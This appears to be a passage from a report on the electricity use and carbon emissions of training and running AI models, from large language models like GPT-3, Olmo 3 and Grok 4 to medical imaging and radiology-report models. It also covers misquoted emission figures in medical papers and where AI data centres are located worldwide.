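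The number of weights is a poor guide to electricity use. GShard-600B had more than three times as many weights as GPT-3 but took about a fiftieth of the electricity to train, because it activates only 0.25% of them for each piece of text. Patterson and colleagues present such sparse models as one of the main ways to save energy.

Electricity use alone is a poor guide to emissions. *BLOOM* (2022) describes an open multilingual model almost exactly as large as GPT-3. Training GPT-3 used three times as much electricity but emitted 22 times as much carbon. BLOOM was trained on Jean Zay, a French supercomputer whose electricity emitted 57 grams per kWh. At the US average of 385 grams given in *LLaMA* (2023), training BLOOM would have emitted about 167 tonnes.

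BLOOM's 25 tonnes cover only the electricity that the final run used. A fuller study of the model also counted the cluster's idle power and the manufacture of its hardware. The 25-tonne figure also leaves out data-centre overhead (PUE), which is probably why *LLaMA* gives 27 tonnes.

Meta's reports on its Llama models also give electricity use and emissions for the final training runs. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) point out in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that these estimates are too high because they assume every GPU drew its full rated power throughout. Meta also treats carbon intensity differently from one release to the next, so differences in reported emissions between Llama generations may reflect a change in method.

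Morrison and colleagues' own figures for Olmo 3 are the most detailed so far for a language model. Olmo 3 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, and has versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The team measured the power of each GPU several times a second and got the PUE and carbon intensity from the data centre in Texas and its electricity supplier. To include the rest of the server and the network, they multiplied the GPUs' power by 1.74, a factor from Epoch AI, so that part of the total is an estimate.

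The first and longest stage of training the larger Olmo model took 1,423 MWh. That is more than it took to train GPT-3, which has over five times as many weights. Training a small model can take many operations if developers use a great deal of text.

### Experiments and failed runs

Most of the figures above leave out the work that came before the final run. In 2019, Strubell and colleagues also examined the logs of one of Strubell's own projects, which developed a program to analyse the grammar of sentences. Over about six months, the team had run 4,789 training jobs. Some crashed within three minutes and others ran for nine days, and together they took 27 years of GPU time. A single training run emitted an estimated 39 pounds of CO2e, but the whole project emitted 78,468 pounds, or 36 tonnes.

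Strubell and colleagues estimated that the project's electricity would cost $9,870 at US prices, and that renting the GPUs would cost between $103,000 and $350,000. For a university with a small budget, the rent would be a much bigger obstacle than the electricity bill.

Nobody can train a very large model thousands of times, so the final run makes up a larger share of the total. BLOOM's final run produced about 37% of the emissions from all its computing, and earlier runs and evaluation produced the rest. Meta's developers estimated that the total for OPT, a similar model, was about twice that of its final run. Morrison and colleagues found roughly the same ratio for the earlier OLMo models.

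For Olmo 3, the final training runs' share of GPU-hours fell to 18%. Development took 6.85 million of the project's 8.34 million GPU-hours. That total excludes another 4.9 million hours spent generating training text on a different kind of chip. Reporting only the final runs would have understated the computing about fivefold.

Morrison and colleagues attribute the change to the number of stages in training a modern language model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Developers then train it on more carefully selected text, show it examples of good answers, teach it which of two answers people prefer, and reward it for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. Each stage has its own settings to test. Experiments took 68.5% of the GPU-hours in pretraining and 97.5% in the stage with selected text, because in that stage the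 team tried many mixtures of data and the final run was short.

The last stage uses especially large amounts of electricity for "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Once the shared training was finished, training the 32-billion-weight reasoning model took 17 times as much electricity as training the ordinary version. Most of that electricity was used to generate practice answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The GPUs that adjusted the weights were idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for those answers.

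Failed runs seem to account for only a small part of development computing. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that they used about a tenth of the computing needed to develop Moshi, a speech model. Ablations, in which researchers remove or change one component to see whether it matters, used another tenth. 42% of all runs used less than one GPU-day each and hardly affected the total. Avoiding crashes would therefore save much less than running fewer or smaller experiments.

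The largest companies do not publish such logs, but some of their spending is known. Epoch AI first estimated from OpenAI's 2024 spending that final training runs took only a minority of its research computing. In January 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research computing as they prepared to go public. Epoch AI compared these figures with the likely cost of training the models they had released. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that final runs accounted for less than 25% of spending on research computing at all three companies. Morrison and colleagues give the range as 10% to 23%.

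These percentages are shares of spending, which does not rise exactly in line with electricity use. The spending also covers basic research and experiments for models that the companies never released, so not all of it should be attributed to one product. Still, the percentages suggest that older rules of thumb were too low. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run, but if the final run accounts for less than 25% of the total, the multiple is more than 4.

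If xAI's research followed the same pattern, Grok 4's final training run and the work leading up to it would together have emitted at least 600,000 tonnes. xAI has published no data that would confirm or rule out this figure.

Research also takes a larger share of the leading companies' computing than older figures from Facebook suggest, where inference took 70%. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), OpenAI put about three-quarters of its spending on computing into research and development in 2024, and about half in 2025. Anthropic put in about 60% in 2025. Its paying customers accounted for at most 38% that year and at most 27% in the first half of 2026, but the remainder includes free users and the company's own use of its models as well as research, so these figures don't give research's exact share.

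### The forecast that emissions would shrink

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, expected total emissions from training to fall. They argued that four good practices could cut the energy used in training by a factor of up to 100 and the emissions by a factor of up to 1,000. If the whole field adopted these practices, the savings would outweigh the growth in computing.

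Their 2021 paper shows how such savings can add up. Training a large Transformer on GPUs in an average US data centre took 316 kWh and emitted 136 kilograms. Training the improved design on Google's own chips in Iowa took 30 kWh and emitted 2.4 kilograms, 57 times less. The reduction came from a better network, more efficient chips, a lower PUE and cleaner electricity.

The last of these depends on whether purchased wind power is deducted. Google subtracted the wind power it had bought for the same hours on the same local grid, a stricter rule than matching purchases over a whole year. Without that deduction, the Iowa run emitted 14.3 kilograms, so the reduction was closer to tenfold.

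The evidence was mixed when Google's researchers published their forecast. *Counting Carbon* (2023) examined 95 models from a nine-year period and found no consistent rise in emissions within each type of task. Emissions for machine translation peaked in 2019 and then fell. But the sample did not represent the whole field, and it predated the training of today's largest models.

Since then, emissions from the largest training runs have risen sharply. Grok 4's final run emitted well over 100 times as much as GPT-3's, even on the lower of the two available estimates. Both models were among the largest of their time, so they are weak evidence about typical models. Ostrovsky finds that the power needed to train a leading model has also grown, roughly doubling every year.

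Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) conclude in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* that attempts to reduce carbon emissions have not stopped these impacts from growing. They add that frequently replacing hardware with more efficient chips moves some of the damage to the factories and mines that supply the new equipment.

The trend also appears at a non-profit developer. The 4,251 tonnes for Olmo 3 are almost nine times the total for the earlier OLMo models. Part of the rise comes from an allowance for servers and networks that the earlier study left out. Without it, the increase would be about fivefold, and would still partly reflect larger models and more stages of training.

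Patterson and colleagues were right that training would become more efficient. Ostrovsky notes that the energy needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen quickly, but developers have used the energy saved, and much more, to build larger models. Patterson and colleagues' forecast also depended on everybody adopting the good practices, including the use of renewable electricity. By Ostrovsky's estimate, however, the non-renewable share of data centres' electricity rose from about 60% in 2020 to 65% in 2026, as companies installed gas turbines to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

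Nobody has added up the emissions from all model training worldwide, so the forecast of a plateau has not been tested exactly. But a plateau looks very unlikely so far, because the power needed to train leading models is doubling each year and some of it comes from new gas turbines.

### Misquoted figures in medical papers

The "five cars" estimate has spread through medical research without the details that explain it. *Transformers in Healthcare* (2023), a survey of language and image models for medicine, cites Strubell and colleagues for the claim that training "a large-scale deep learning model" produces 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide. The survey omits the architecture search behind that figure and the correction that Patterson and colleagues published two years earlier.

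*Evidence-based clinical engineering*, a paper on finding reports of faulty health software, attributes about 300,000 kilograms of emissions to training even "a small NLP model" (a program for processing language). This is again the same as five cars. It is also about 17,000 times Strubell and colleagues' estimate for training such a program once, which was 39 pounds, or 18 kilograms.

A more recent paper on medical images, *MedicalRec* (2026), does mention the architecture search, but it repeats the original estimate of 626,000 pounds, which Google researchers had reduced to about 7,100 five years earlier.

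The claim is misleading because 284 tonnes is too low for the largest language models and far too high for most medical models. Training GPT-3 emitted almost twice that amount, and training Grok 4 emitted several hundred times as much. Selvan and colleagues estimated that the brain-tumour job described earlier used 66.1 kWh, which would produce about 32 kilograms of emissions if the electricity came from gas. A hospital that relied on the surveys' figure would overestimate the emissions from such a job by a factor of nearly 9,000.

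In *Application of AI and digital health tools in public health management*, a review of the use of AI for type 2 diabetes, Yu (2026) writes that one training session for a deep learning model emits 2.5 tons of carbon dioxide, equal to the annual emissions of 500 rural households in Kenya.

Dividing one number by the other gives 5 kilograms per household per year. Burning two litres of kerosene emits about that much, so a family that regularly used a kerosene lamp would exceed it within months. Strubell and colleagues put the world average at 11,023 pounds, or 5 tonnes, per person per year. Rural Kenyans emit much less than that, but a household is very unlikely to emit only a thousandth of what one average person does.

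The number might be plausible if it covered only electricity. A home that used 50 kWh a year, enough for a few lights and a phone, would cause 5 kilograms of emissions on a grid that emits 100 grams per kWh. But Yu wrote about the households' emissions in general.

Yu's source for the comparison is *Research on Artificial-Intelligence-Assisted Medicine* (Gou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a long survey of medical AI. Its abstract and introduction cover the technology's history, market and uses, and mention neither carbon emissions nor Kenya. Yu cites the same survey for statements about data privacy and mobile networks. Yu does not name the model, the hardware or the training time, so a reader cannot repeat the calculation.

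Without those details, the figure of 2.5 tons is hard to interpret. It is about 18 times what Patterson and colleagues calculated for a large Transformer in an average US data centre, and less than half a per cent of the figure for GPT-3. If the electricity came from gas, 2.5 tons would correspond to about 5,100 kWh, enough to run 77 of the brain-tumour jobs.

Yu concludes that this carbon footprint is "economically unaffordable" for countries with chronic energy shortages. But a clinic pays for electricity and equipment, not for carbon. At 20 US cents per kWh, 5,100 kWh would cost about $1,000, about half of the $2,000 that Yu gives as the average yearly cost of maintaining a clinic's AI tools.

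## What medical models cost to develop and run

The few measured figures for medical models are far lower than the "five cars" estimate. *Evaluating the environmental sustainability of AI in radiology* (Thomson, Perdomo-Lampignano and colleagues, 2025) found only six clinical studies with figures for a model's energy use or emissions among 4,449 search results. Selvan and colleagues' work on nnU-Net is still one of the most useful sources because it gives enough detail for readers to check the arithmetic.

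### Three nnU-Net training jobs

Besides the 484 brain scans described earlier, Selvan and colleagues used two much smaller sets of images. One had 30 microscope images for training, each showing several thousand cell nuclei that experts had outlined. The other had 20 MRI scans of the heart, in which nnU-Net outlined the left atrium, one of the upper chambers. They ran everything on the same desktop workstation, whose GPU was an RTX 3090, a consumer model with 24 gigabytes of memory.

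The table covers all five training runs on each set, at 1,000 rounds per run. Selvan and colleagues expressed emissions as the distance a car would travel to emit the same amount, which the table converts to kilograms of CO2e at about 120 grams per kilometre, the rate their tracking tool used.

| Images | Time | Electricity | Electricity at full precision | Denmark | World average | Estonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
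| Cell nuclei | 62 hours | 30.2 kWh | 35.1 kWh | 8 kg | 14 kg | 26 kg |
| Heart | 117 hours | 48.9 kWh | 65.8 kWh | 13 kg | 23 kg | 43 kg |
| Brain tumours | 368 hours | 66.1 kWh | 84.6 kWh | 18 kg | 31 kg | 58 kg |

The team ran only the cell nuclei job to the end. They stopped the heart runs after 100 rounds and the brain runs after 50, then forecast the rest with Carbontracker. As a result, the whole study used about 40 kWh of electricity instead of roughly 330. *Carbontracker* (2020), the tool's paper, reports that its energy forecasts for three other sets of medical images were off by 5% to 19%. With an error of 19%, the true figure for the brain job could be between about 55 and 82 kWh.

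Running time was a poor guide to electricity use. The brain job took six times as long as the cell nuclei job but used only 2.2 times as much electricity, because it drew about 180 watts on average, compared with nearly 490. The GPU was probably idle for much of the time while the brain scans loaded, since they are large files that combine several types of MRI image.

#### Precision and location

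The two electricity columns compare full precision, which stores each number in 32 bits, with mixed precision, which uses 16 bits wherever the extra rounding does little harm. Mixed precision gives the GPU less data to move and lets it calculate faster. This saved 14% of the electricity for the cell nuclei, 26% for the heart and 22% for the brain. nnU-Net uses mixed precision by default, so hospitals that install it get the saving automatically.

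Location made a larger difference to emissions. The table shows a roughly threefold gap between Denmark and Estonia, and the true gap may be wider. Selvan and colleagues say the Danish figures use the yearly average of 193 grams per kWh, but the distances they give match the 266 grams they recorded during the experiments. At the yearly average, the job would emit about 13 kilograms in Denmark, and the Estonian figure would be 4.5 times as high.

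#### From one job to a whole conference

Selvan and colleagues also estimated emissions for MICCAI, a large yearly conference on medical image computing. Of the 531 papers it accepted in 2021, 143 had "segment" in the title, meaning that they dealt with outlining organs, tumours or cells. The team assumed that each of the 143 had trained nnU-Net on one set of two-dimensional images, emitting 14.7 kilograms, for a total of 2,102 kilograms. Because the conference accepts about 30% of submissions, they tripled this to 6,306 kilograms to include rejected papers.

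They compared this with the yearly emissions of about 27 people in a low-income country. It is a little more than the 5 tonnes a year that Strubell and colleagues gave for the average person worldwide. The estimate is deliberately low. It leaves out trial runs and doesn't account for most papers testing several models on several sets of images. Even if the true figure were 90 times as high, a year of this research would have emitted about as much as GPT-3's final training run.

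Training the brain model used about one five-millionth of the electricity estimated for training Grok 4. An MRI examination uses about 20 kWh on average (Ota, Yamashiro and colleagues, 2026, *Green radiology (part 1)*), so training the model took about as much electricity as scanning three patients.

#### A smaller model for kidney tumours

Simpler networks need even less energy. In *A Study on Energy Consumption in AI-Driven Medical Image Segmentation*, Prajwal, Pawan and colleagues (2025) trained a network to outline kidneys and kidney tumours on CT scans, one slice at a time. Training for 50 rounds used 5.2 kWh, according to CodeCarbon.

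They also tried two designs that replace the network's standard calculations with lighter ones. These cut the number of weights from 7.2 million to about 1 million, but training used 11% more electricity with one design and 17% more with the other. Both designs break the work into many small steps, so the GPU fetches data from memory more often. Mixed precision cut the electricity used to train one of them to 4.6 kWh, the lowest of any version, but the standard network outlined tumours better, with a best Dice score of 0.73 against 0.67 and 0.68 for the lighter designs.

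### Scoring accuracy and emissions together

A developer choosing between models has to weigh accuracy against energy use. Lan, Strauch and colleagues (2024), in *Ecologically sustainable benchmarking of AI models for histopathology*, proposed combining the two in one number. Histopathology is the study of diseased tissue under a microscope. Laboratories increasingly scan the glass slides of tissue. The images are too large for a model to process at once, so software first cuts them into small square tiles.

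Lan and colleagues compared five models on two tasks. One was to distinguish three types of kidney cancer. The other, harder task was to tell whether a transplanted kidney was healthy, being rejected or affected by another disease. They trained the models on slides from other institutions and tested them on slides from their own hospital in Aachen, Germany.

TransMIL and CLAM extract features from all the tiles and learn which tiles matter for the diagnosis. InceptionV3 and the vision transformer (ViT) are general image models that classify each tile before the software combines the results. Prov-GigaPath is a foundation model, a large model trained on a broad collection of data so that others can adapt it to many tasks.

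The table gives their energy use for training on 1,000 slides and for analysing one slide, with 1,000 tiles per slide. The emissions are for German electricity.

| Model | Training | Emissions from training | One slide | Emissions from one slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransMIL | 11.3 kWh | 4.1 kg | 0.128 Wh | 0.046 g |
| CLAM | 11.7 kWh | 4.2 kg | 0.132 Wh | 0.048 g |
| InceptionV3 | 10.6 kWh | 3.8 kg | 0.201 Wh | 0.073 g |
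| ViT | 23.9 kWh | 8.6 kg | 0.170 Wh | 0.065 g |
| Prov-GigaPath | 42.6 kWh | 15.4 kg | 0.630 Wh | 0.229 g |

Lan and colleagues write that training InceptionV3 and ViT emitted more than 600 times as much as training TransMIL and CLAM. But in their table, InceptionV3 has the lowest training emissions of all the models, and ViT's are only about twice TransMIL's.

#### How the score works

They call their measure the environmentally sustainable performance score, or ESPer. For a single use of a model, it works out as:

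score = performance² ÷ e^(w × relative emissions)

Performance can be any measure that runs from 0 to 1. Lan and colleagues mainly used the AUROC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random case with a disease above a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Relative emissions range from 0 for the lowest-emitting model in the comparison to 1 for the highest. The number e is about 2.72, and w is a weight between 0 and 1, which Lan and colleagues set to 1. Users can lower it if they care less about emissions.

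TransMIL had the lowest emissions, so its score was the square of its AUROC. On the kidney cancers, its AUROC was about 0.98 and its score was 0.96. Prov-GigaPath was almost as accurate, with an AUROC of about 0.97, but it had the highest emissions, so the formula divided its squared AUROC by 2.72, giving a score of 0.35.

This method's weakness is that it ignores how large the emissions are. It divides the highest emitter's result by 2.72, whether that model emits a fifth of a gram more than the others or a tonne more. With w at 1, the highest emitter cannot beat the lowest if the lowest has an AUROC above 0.61, because even a perfect result from the highest emitter would score only 0.37.

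Here the difference in emissions between TransMIL and Prov-GigaPath was 0.18 grams per slide. Lan and colleagues cite an estimate that every 4,400 tonnes of added emissions will cause one extra death from heat or cold by 2100. On that basis, choosing Prov-GigaPath over TransMIL would cause one death for every 24 billion slides. If the larger model were even slightly more accurate, the benefit to patients would easily outweigh this harm. But it had no clear advantage in these tests, so TransMIL was still the sensible choice.

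The benchmark is more useful for finding waste within one model. When Lan and colleagues ran TransMIL on the transplant slides with tiles 128 micrometres wide, it emitted 1.87 grams per slide and had an AUROC of 0.64. Tiles twice as wide, with the same number of pixels, reduced emissions to 0.14 grams and raised the AUROC to 0.76. Tiles 1,024 micrometres wide reduced emissions to 0.025 grams but lost too much detail, and the AUROC fell to 0.70. For the kidney cancers, using a random tenth of the tiles gave about the same accuracy as using all of them.

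### Medical foundation models

The 42.6 kWh for Prov-GigaPath covers only adapting the already trained model to a new task. Its developers had trained it on 1.38 billion tiles from 171,189 slides. *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology* reports that training on whole slides took 3,072 GPU-hours on A100s. At their full rated power of 0.4 kilowatts each, the GPUs would have used about 1,230 kWh, or 29 times as much as the adaptation. This estimate excludes the rest of the servers and the earlier training on single tiles.

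Preparing the data may have taken more electricity than that stage of training. The developers used up to 200 computers, each with 32 processor cores, for about 157 hours to cut the slides into tiles. Assuming each computer drew 200 watts, this would have used up to 6,300 kWh. A small laboratory might be able to afford the electricity, but few have 200 computers available.

Medical language models are usually adapted from general ones. In *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2025) adapted versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to medicine, using about two million examples of questions, summaries and other tasks. The four resulting models have between 7 and 72 billion weights. Training them emitted about 1,300 kilograms of carbon dioxide, roughly 40 times the emissions from the brain-tumour job at the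 world's average carbon intensity.

That total excludes the original training of Llama and Qwen, which other companies had already paid for. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues estimate that training such a model from scratch costs tens of millions of dollars. For developers with small budgets, saving that money by starting from a free model matters far more than the 1.3 tonnes of emissions from adapting it.

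### A year of slides at one hospital

Emissions from using a model depend on how many patients it serves. The Institute of Pathology in Aachen handled 35,552 cases and 237,179 slides in 2019. In *Operational greenhouse-gas emissions of deep learning in digital pathology*, Vafaei Sadr, Bülow and colleagues (2023) estimated the greenhouse gases that would be emitted if deep learning models analysed them.

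The researchers first scanned 363 slides from 13 breast and prostate cancer cases to measure image size and how much of each slide contained tissue. They then measured the energy that 30 models used to process the same 10 million tiles. Twenty of the models classified images and ten drew outlines. From each group, they picked one model with low, one with medium and one with high emissions, and scaled the results up to a year's work.

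Running one large model on every tile of the year's breast and prostate slides would emit 7.65 tonnes of CO2e. Running seven large models per case, for tasks such as grading the cancer and predicting its response to treatment, would emit 100.56 tonnes. Emissions would be 13 times as high with seven times as many models, probably because some of the added models draw outlines, which takes more computing than classifying.

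For all the institute's slides, emissions ranged from 3.6 to 2,795 tonnes a year. By comparison, scanning them would emit about 0.9 tonnes.

Lan and colleagues' later measurements suggest that even the 7.65 tonnes may be far too high for a laboratory that sets up its software carefully. That total works out to 256 grams for each of the 29,878 breast and prostate slides, over 1,000 times the benchmark's figure of 0.229 grams for Prov-GigaPath. At the benchmark's rate, the same year's work would emit about 7 kilograms.

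The two studies used different GPUs and models, but the number of tiles probably explains much of the difference. The benchmark assumed 1,000 tiles per slide, while the 7.65-tonne figure included every tile, even those showing only bare glass.

#### Where the 16 million tonnes come from

Vafaei Sadr and colleagues estimated that deep learning in pathology could produce up to 16 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year worldwide, about 100 times the estimate for training Grok 4. Absorbing that much would take 0.22% of the world's forests. They assumed 173 million cases, so the total is about 92 kilograms per case, or six times Truhn and colleagues' figure for an entire MRI examination.

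The figure is so high mainly because of the model's size. Vafaei Sadr and colleagues imagined a single model that could do every task and gave it 540 billion weights, as many as Google's language model PaLM. No such model existed for pathology. They plotted emissions against the number of weights for their 30 much smaller models and extended the trend to 540 billion. Their uncertainty range of 6.8 to 37.6 million tonnes assumes that the trend continues that far beyond the data.

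It may well not. GShard-600B had more weights than PaLM but activated only a tiny fraction of them at a time. PaLM's weights would also take up more than 1,000 gigabytes at two bytes each, many times the memory of the single workstation GPU that the calculation relies on.

The number of cases is also uncertain and may be too low. No international count of pathology cases exists, so the team estimated the total from the number of cancer cases, assuming the same ratio of cancer to other cases as in Aachen. For Germany, this method gave 4.6 million cases a year, whereas a survey by the German pathologists' association suggested 17.6 million. The estimate also assumes that every laboratory scans its slides and runs the model on all of them, though many laboratories in poorer countries have no scanner.

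Vafaei Sadr and colleagues also projected emissions to 2050. In their worst case, emissions would reach about 7.6 billion tonnes a year by 2032, as much as all the world's forests absorb. To reach that level, emissions would have to grow almost 500-fold in less than a decade, mainly because of ever larger models. The team calls these projections theoretical and warns that they rest on inaccurate data.

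#### What the savings would be

The same study suggests that most of these emissions would be avoidable. Running seven small models per case, only on tiles that contain tissue, would cut the worldwide total to about 0.1 million tonnes, 141 times less than with the giant model. At the Aachen institute, the choice of tiles and model size changed the seven-model set-up's emissions by a factor of up to 53.

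Smaller models can be at least as accurate as larger ones. Vafaei Sadr and colleagues trained 13 models to distinguish types of kidney cancer. VGG16, an older and simpler design, was more accurate than the much newer ConvNeXt and produced about an eighth of the carbon emissions.

Pruning, which removes the weights that contribute least, saved less. The team could prune 40% of VGG16 and 20% of ConvNeXt without losing accuracy, and this lowered emissions by 20% to 30%.

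The largest claimed cut in emissions came from pathomics, in which two ordinary deep learning models find the tissue and outline structures such as cells or glands. Conventional software then measures the structures' size and shape and looks for statistical links with disease. Vafaei Sadr and colleagues estimated that this would emit 147 times less than the giant model. But they assumed that the measurements would answer every question a pathologist might have, and the giant model did not exist. Seven small models on tissue already emit 141 times less than the giant model, so pathomics would emit only slightly less than they do.

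Estimates of emissions depend heavily on the assumed model. Prajwal and colleagues' kidney network used 1.43 watt-hours per case. They calculated that analysing one CT scan for each of the world's 20 million new cancer cases a year would take 28,540 kWh. That is about what two or three American households use in a year, although Prajwal and colleagues describe the demand as significant. Generating all of that electricity from gas would emit about 14 tonnes, less than a millionth of the Aachen study's top figure. A CT examination takes 1 to 3 kWh, according to Ota and colleagues, so the model adds around 0.1% to the energy used.

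### Language models that label radiology reports

Hospitals also use deep learning on text. To train an image model, developers need to know what each scan shows, and radiologists' reports often contain this information. Somebody has to turn those reports into labels, such as whether the patient had a blood clot in the lungs and how large it was.

Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling*, compared four ways of labelling 2,923 reports from a network of 14 German hospitals. Radiologists had written the reports using a template, and each report needed 14 labels. In the first method, eight radiologists read the reports. In the second, a short program looked for fixed phrases. The third gave every report to a language model. The fourth ran the program first and gave the language model only the entries the program could not interpret.

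Fink and colleagues tested 22 language models. Eighteen were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran on a workstation in the hospital. The other four were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, which ran on the provider's computers, so the team could not estimate their emissions. The table gives averages. A report counts as correct only if all 14 labels were right.

| Method | Correct reports | Time | Cost | Emissions |
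|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 95.0% | 32.8 hours | €1,229.50 | not estimated |
| Program only | 91.3% | under 1 second | not measured | not measured |
| Language model only | 85.1% | 12.4 hours | €2.60 | 1.4 kg |
| Program, then language model | 98.5% | 1.8 hours | €0.40 | 0.2 kg |

The simple program beat the average language model and finished in less than a second. Combining the program with a language model worked better still. Fink and colleagues found that adding the program typically cut a language model's running time, cost and emissions by about 85%, because the model had much less to process.

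Larger language models were not always more accurate. Qwen3-14b, with 14 billion weights, labelled 95.5% of reports correctly and emitted 0.33 grams per report. A version with 32 billion weights labelled 94.1% correctly and emitted 0.70 grams. The version with 1.7 billion weights emitted only 0.09 grams but mislabelled more than a fifth of the reports.

The reported accuracy of the combined method is probably too high. When establishing the correct labels, two senior radiologists checked only the entries that the program had marked as invalid. The team accepted every valid label from the program as correct. If one of those labels was wrong, the radiologists and language models that disagreed with it would be marked wrong, but the combined method would not.

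For open-weight models, Fink and colleagues' costs included only the extra electricity used while a model was working. They left out the workstation, whose GPU had 48 gigabytes of memory, the power it drew while idle, and the staff time needed to write and maintain the program. They warn against reading the comparison as a case for replacing radiologists.

Still, an open-weight model used only €1.60 of electricity on average for all 2,923 reports, even without the program. A hospital that already has a suitable GPU would therefore save hundreds of euros in working time for each batch.

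#### Energy per chatbot query

Ordinary chatbots use a similar amount of energy. Ostrovsky reports that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Generating that electricity from gas would emit about 0.3 grams of carbon dioxide, almost the same as labelling one report with Qwen3-14b. A doctor who sent 50 such messages every day would use about 11 kWh a year, roughly half the electricity of one MRI examination.

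Longer tasks use more energy. In tests on French and English medical records, *Leveraging Generative Large Language Models for Temporal Relation Extraction* found that adding worked examples to the instructions always increased emissions, and asking the model to explain its reasoning seemed to increase them further. Ostrovsky notes that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing software, use substantially more energy than chatbots because they take in longer inputs, reason through more intermediate steps and write longer outputs. The figure of 0.6 watt-hours therefore doesn't apply to an agent that works through a patient's whole medical history.

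### When training matters

To compare the energy of training with that of use, developers can spread the training over every time someone uses the model:

energy per use = training energy ÷ number of uses + inference energy

If hospitals used Prajwal and colleagues' kidney model on 10,000 scans, the 5,209 watt-hours used for training would come to 0.52 watt-hours per scan. Inference adds 1.43 watt-hours, for a total of 1.95 per scan, of which training makes up 27%.

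If a model took 66.1 kWh to train, as nnU-Net did for its brain task, training would add 6.6 watt-hours per scan over about 10,000 scans. If inference again took 1.43 watt-hours per scan, the total would be 8.0 watt-hours, and training would account for more than four-fifths of it.

The final training run of Grok 4, a chatbot model, used an estimated 310 GWh. This example assumes that people use the model a trillion times, which is plausible for a very popular service. Ostrovsky reports that ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users in June 2026. If each sent 20 messages a week, they would reach a trillion in under a year.

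Training then comes to 0.31 watt-hours per message. The 0.6 watt-hours for a chatbot's answer includes some development energy, so it is an upper limit for inference. Training and inference together use at most 0.91 watt-hours, of which training is about a third. Training Grok 4 took roughly 60 million times as much electricity as training the kidney model, but training makes up a similar share of the energy per use for both models because Grok 4's training is spread over so many more users.

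If only a billion people each sent the chatbot one message, training would come to 310 watt-hours per message, and inference would add little to the total. The calculation should also include experiments and failed runs. Final runs account for less than a quarter of research computing at the three companies discussed in the previous section. If Grok 4's development followed that pattern, training and development together would come to at least 1.2 watt-hours per message, twice as much as inference.

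#### The break-even point

Dividing the energy used to train a model by the energy needed for one use gives the number of uses at which the two totals are equal. Beyond that number, most of the energy goes into use rather than training.

| Model | Training | One use | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney-tumour model | 5.2 kWh | 1.43 Wh | 3,700 scans |
| TransMIL | 11.3 kWh | 0.128 Wh | 88,000 slides |
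| Prov-GigaPath, adaptation only | 42.6 kWh | 0.63 Wh | 68,000 slides |
| Prov-GigaPath, with slide-level pretraining | about 1,270 kWh | 0.63 Wh | 2 million slides |
| Chatbot with Grok 4's training | 310 GWh | up to 0.6 Wh | at least 520 billion messages |

According to Lan and colleagues, the European Union had about 90,000 cases of kidney cancer in 2019. If TransMIL analysed one slide from each, it would break even in about a year. Prov-GigaPath would need 2 million slides to break even, but this is easier to reach because laboratories can share the same pretrained model for many diseases.

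A single clinic doing two scans a day would take five years to reach the break-even point for the kidney model. If it trained its own model and used it only on its own patients, most of the energy would go into training. Downloading a finished model avoids that training energy, and each extra clinic that uses the same model lowers the training energy per scan.

Developers can also use the formula to choose between two models. In Lan and colleagues' tests, ViT took 13.3 kWh more to train than InceptionV3 but used 0.031 watt-hours less per slide, so it would have to analyse about 430,000 slides to make up the difference. If a model will soon be out of date or serves a rare disease, the option that needs less energy to train may use less overall.

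#### The computer that waits

None of these calculations includes the energy a computer uses while idle between patients, which in a small clinic can be more than all the rest combined. Ota and colleagues cite a study of 32 radiology workstations that used 53,170 kWh in a year, about half of it while idle. Idle use was therefore roughly 830 kWh per workstation.

If a clinic kept a similar computer running just to analyse two scans a day, the idle electricity would be about 1.1 kWh per scan, around 800 times what the kidney model uses. At a busy hospital with 10,000 scans a year, the idle electricity would be 83 watt-hours per scan, still far more than the model uses. Switching the computer off overnight would therefore save more electricity than replacing the model with a smaller one.

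## Access to computing power in poorer countries

A hospital, university or company that wants to train a model, or adapt one to local patients, can buy GPUs, rent them over the internet or seek donated ones. All three are difficult in poorer countries, often for reasons largely unrelated to how much computing a medical model needs.

### Where the data centres are

Researchers at the University of Oxford mapped the data centres where customers can rent AI chips by checking what nine large cloud companies (three American, three Chinese and three European) offered at the end of 2024. In a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished in 2025, Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur reported that 32 countries had such centres and more than 150 had none. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, which draws on the Oxford paper itself, gives the number of countries with centres as 33.

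The nine companies had 225 "cloud regions" (clusters of large, connected data centres), and 132 of these had AI chips. American companies ran 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The United States, China and the European Union together hosted 75 of them, or 57%. Of the 33 countries that hosted regions with AI chips, 24 had chips suitable for training and nine had chips suited only to inference. South Africa was the only one of the 33 in Africa, and Brazil the only one in South America.

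An earlier paper by the Oxford team, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), calls countries with training chips the "Compute North" and those with only inference chips the "Compute South". Countries with neither are in the "Compute Desert".

The map leaves out smaller local companies and university-owned computers. It also counts sites instead of chips, so a site with ten GPUs can look the same as one with ten thousand. Cloud companies do not publish how many GPUs they have at each site, according to the OECD's *ai compute* page, which describes a later version of the method.

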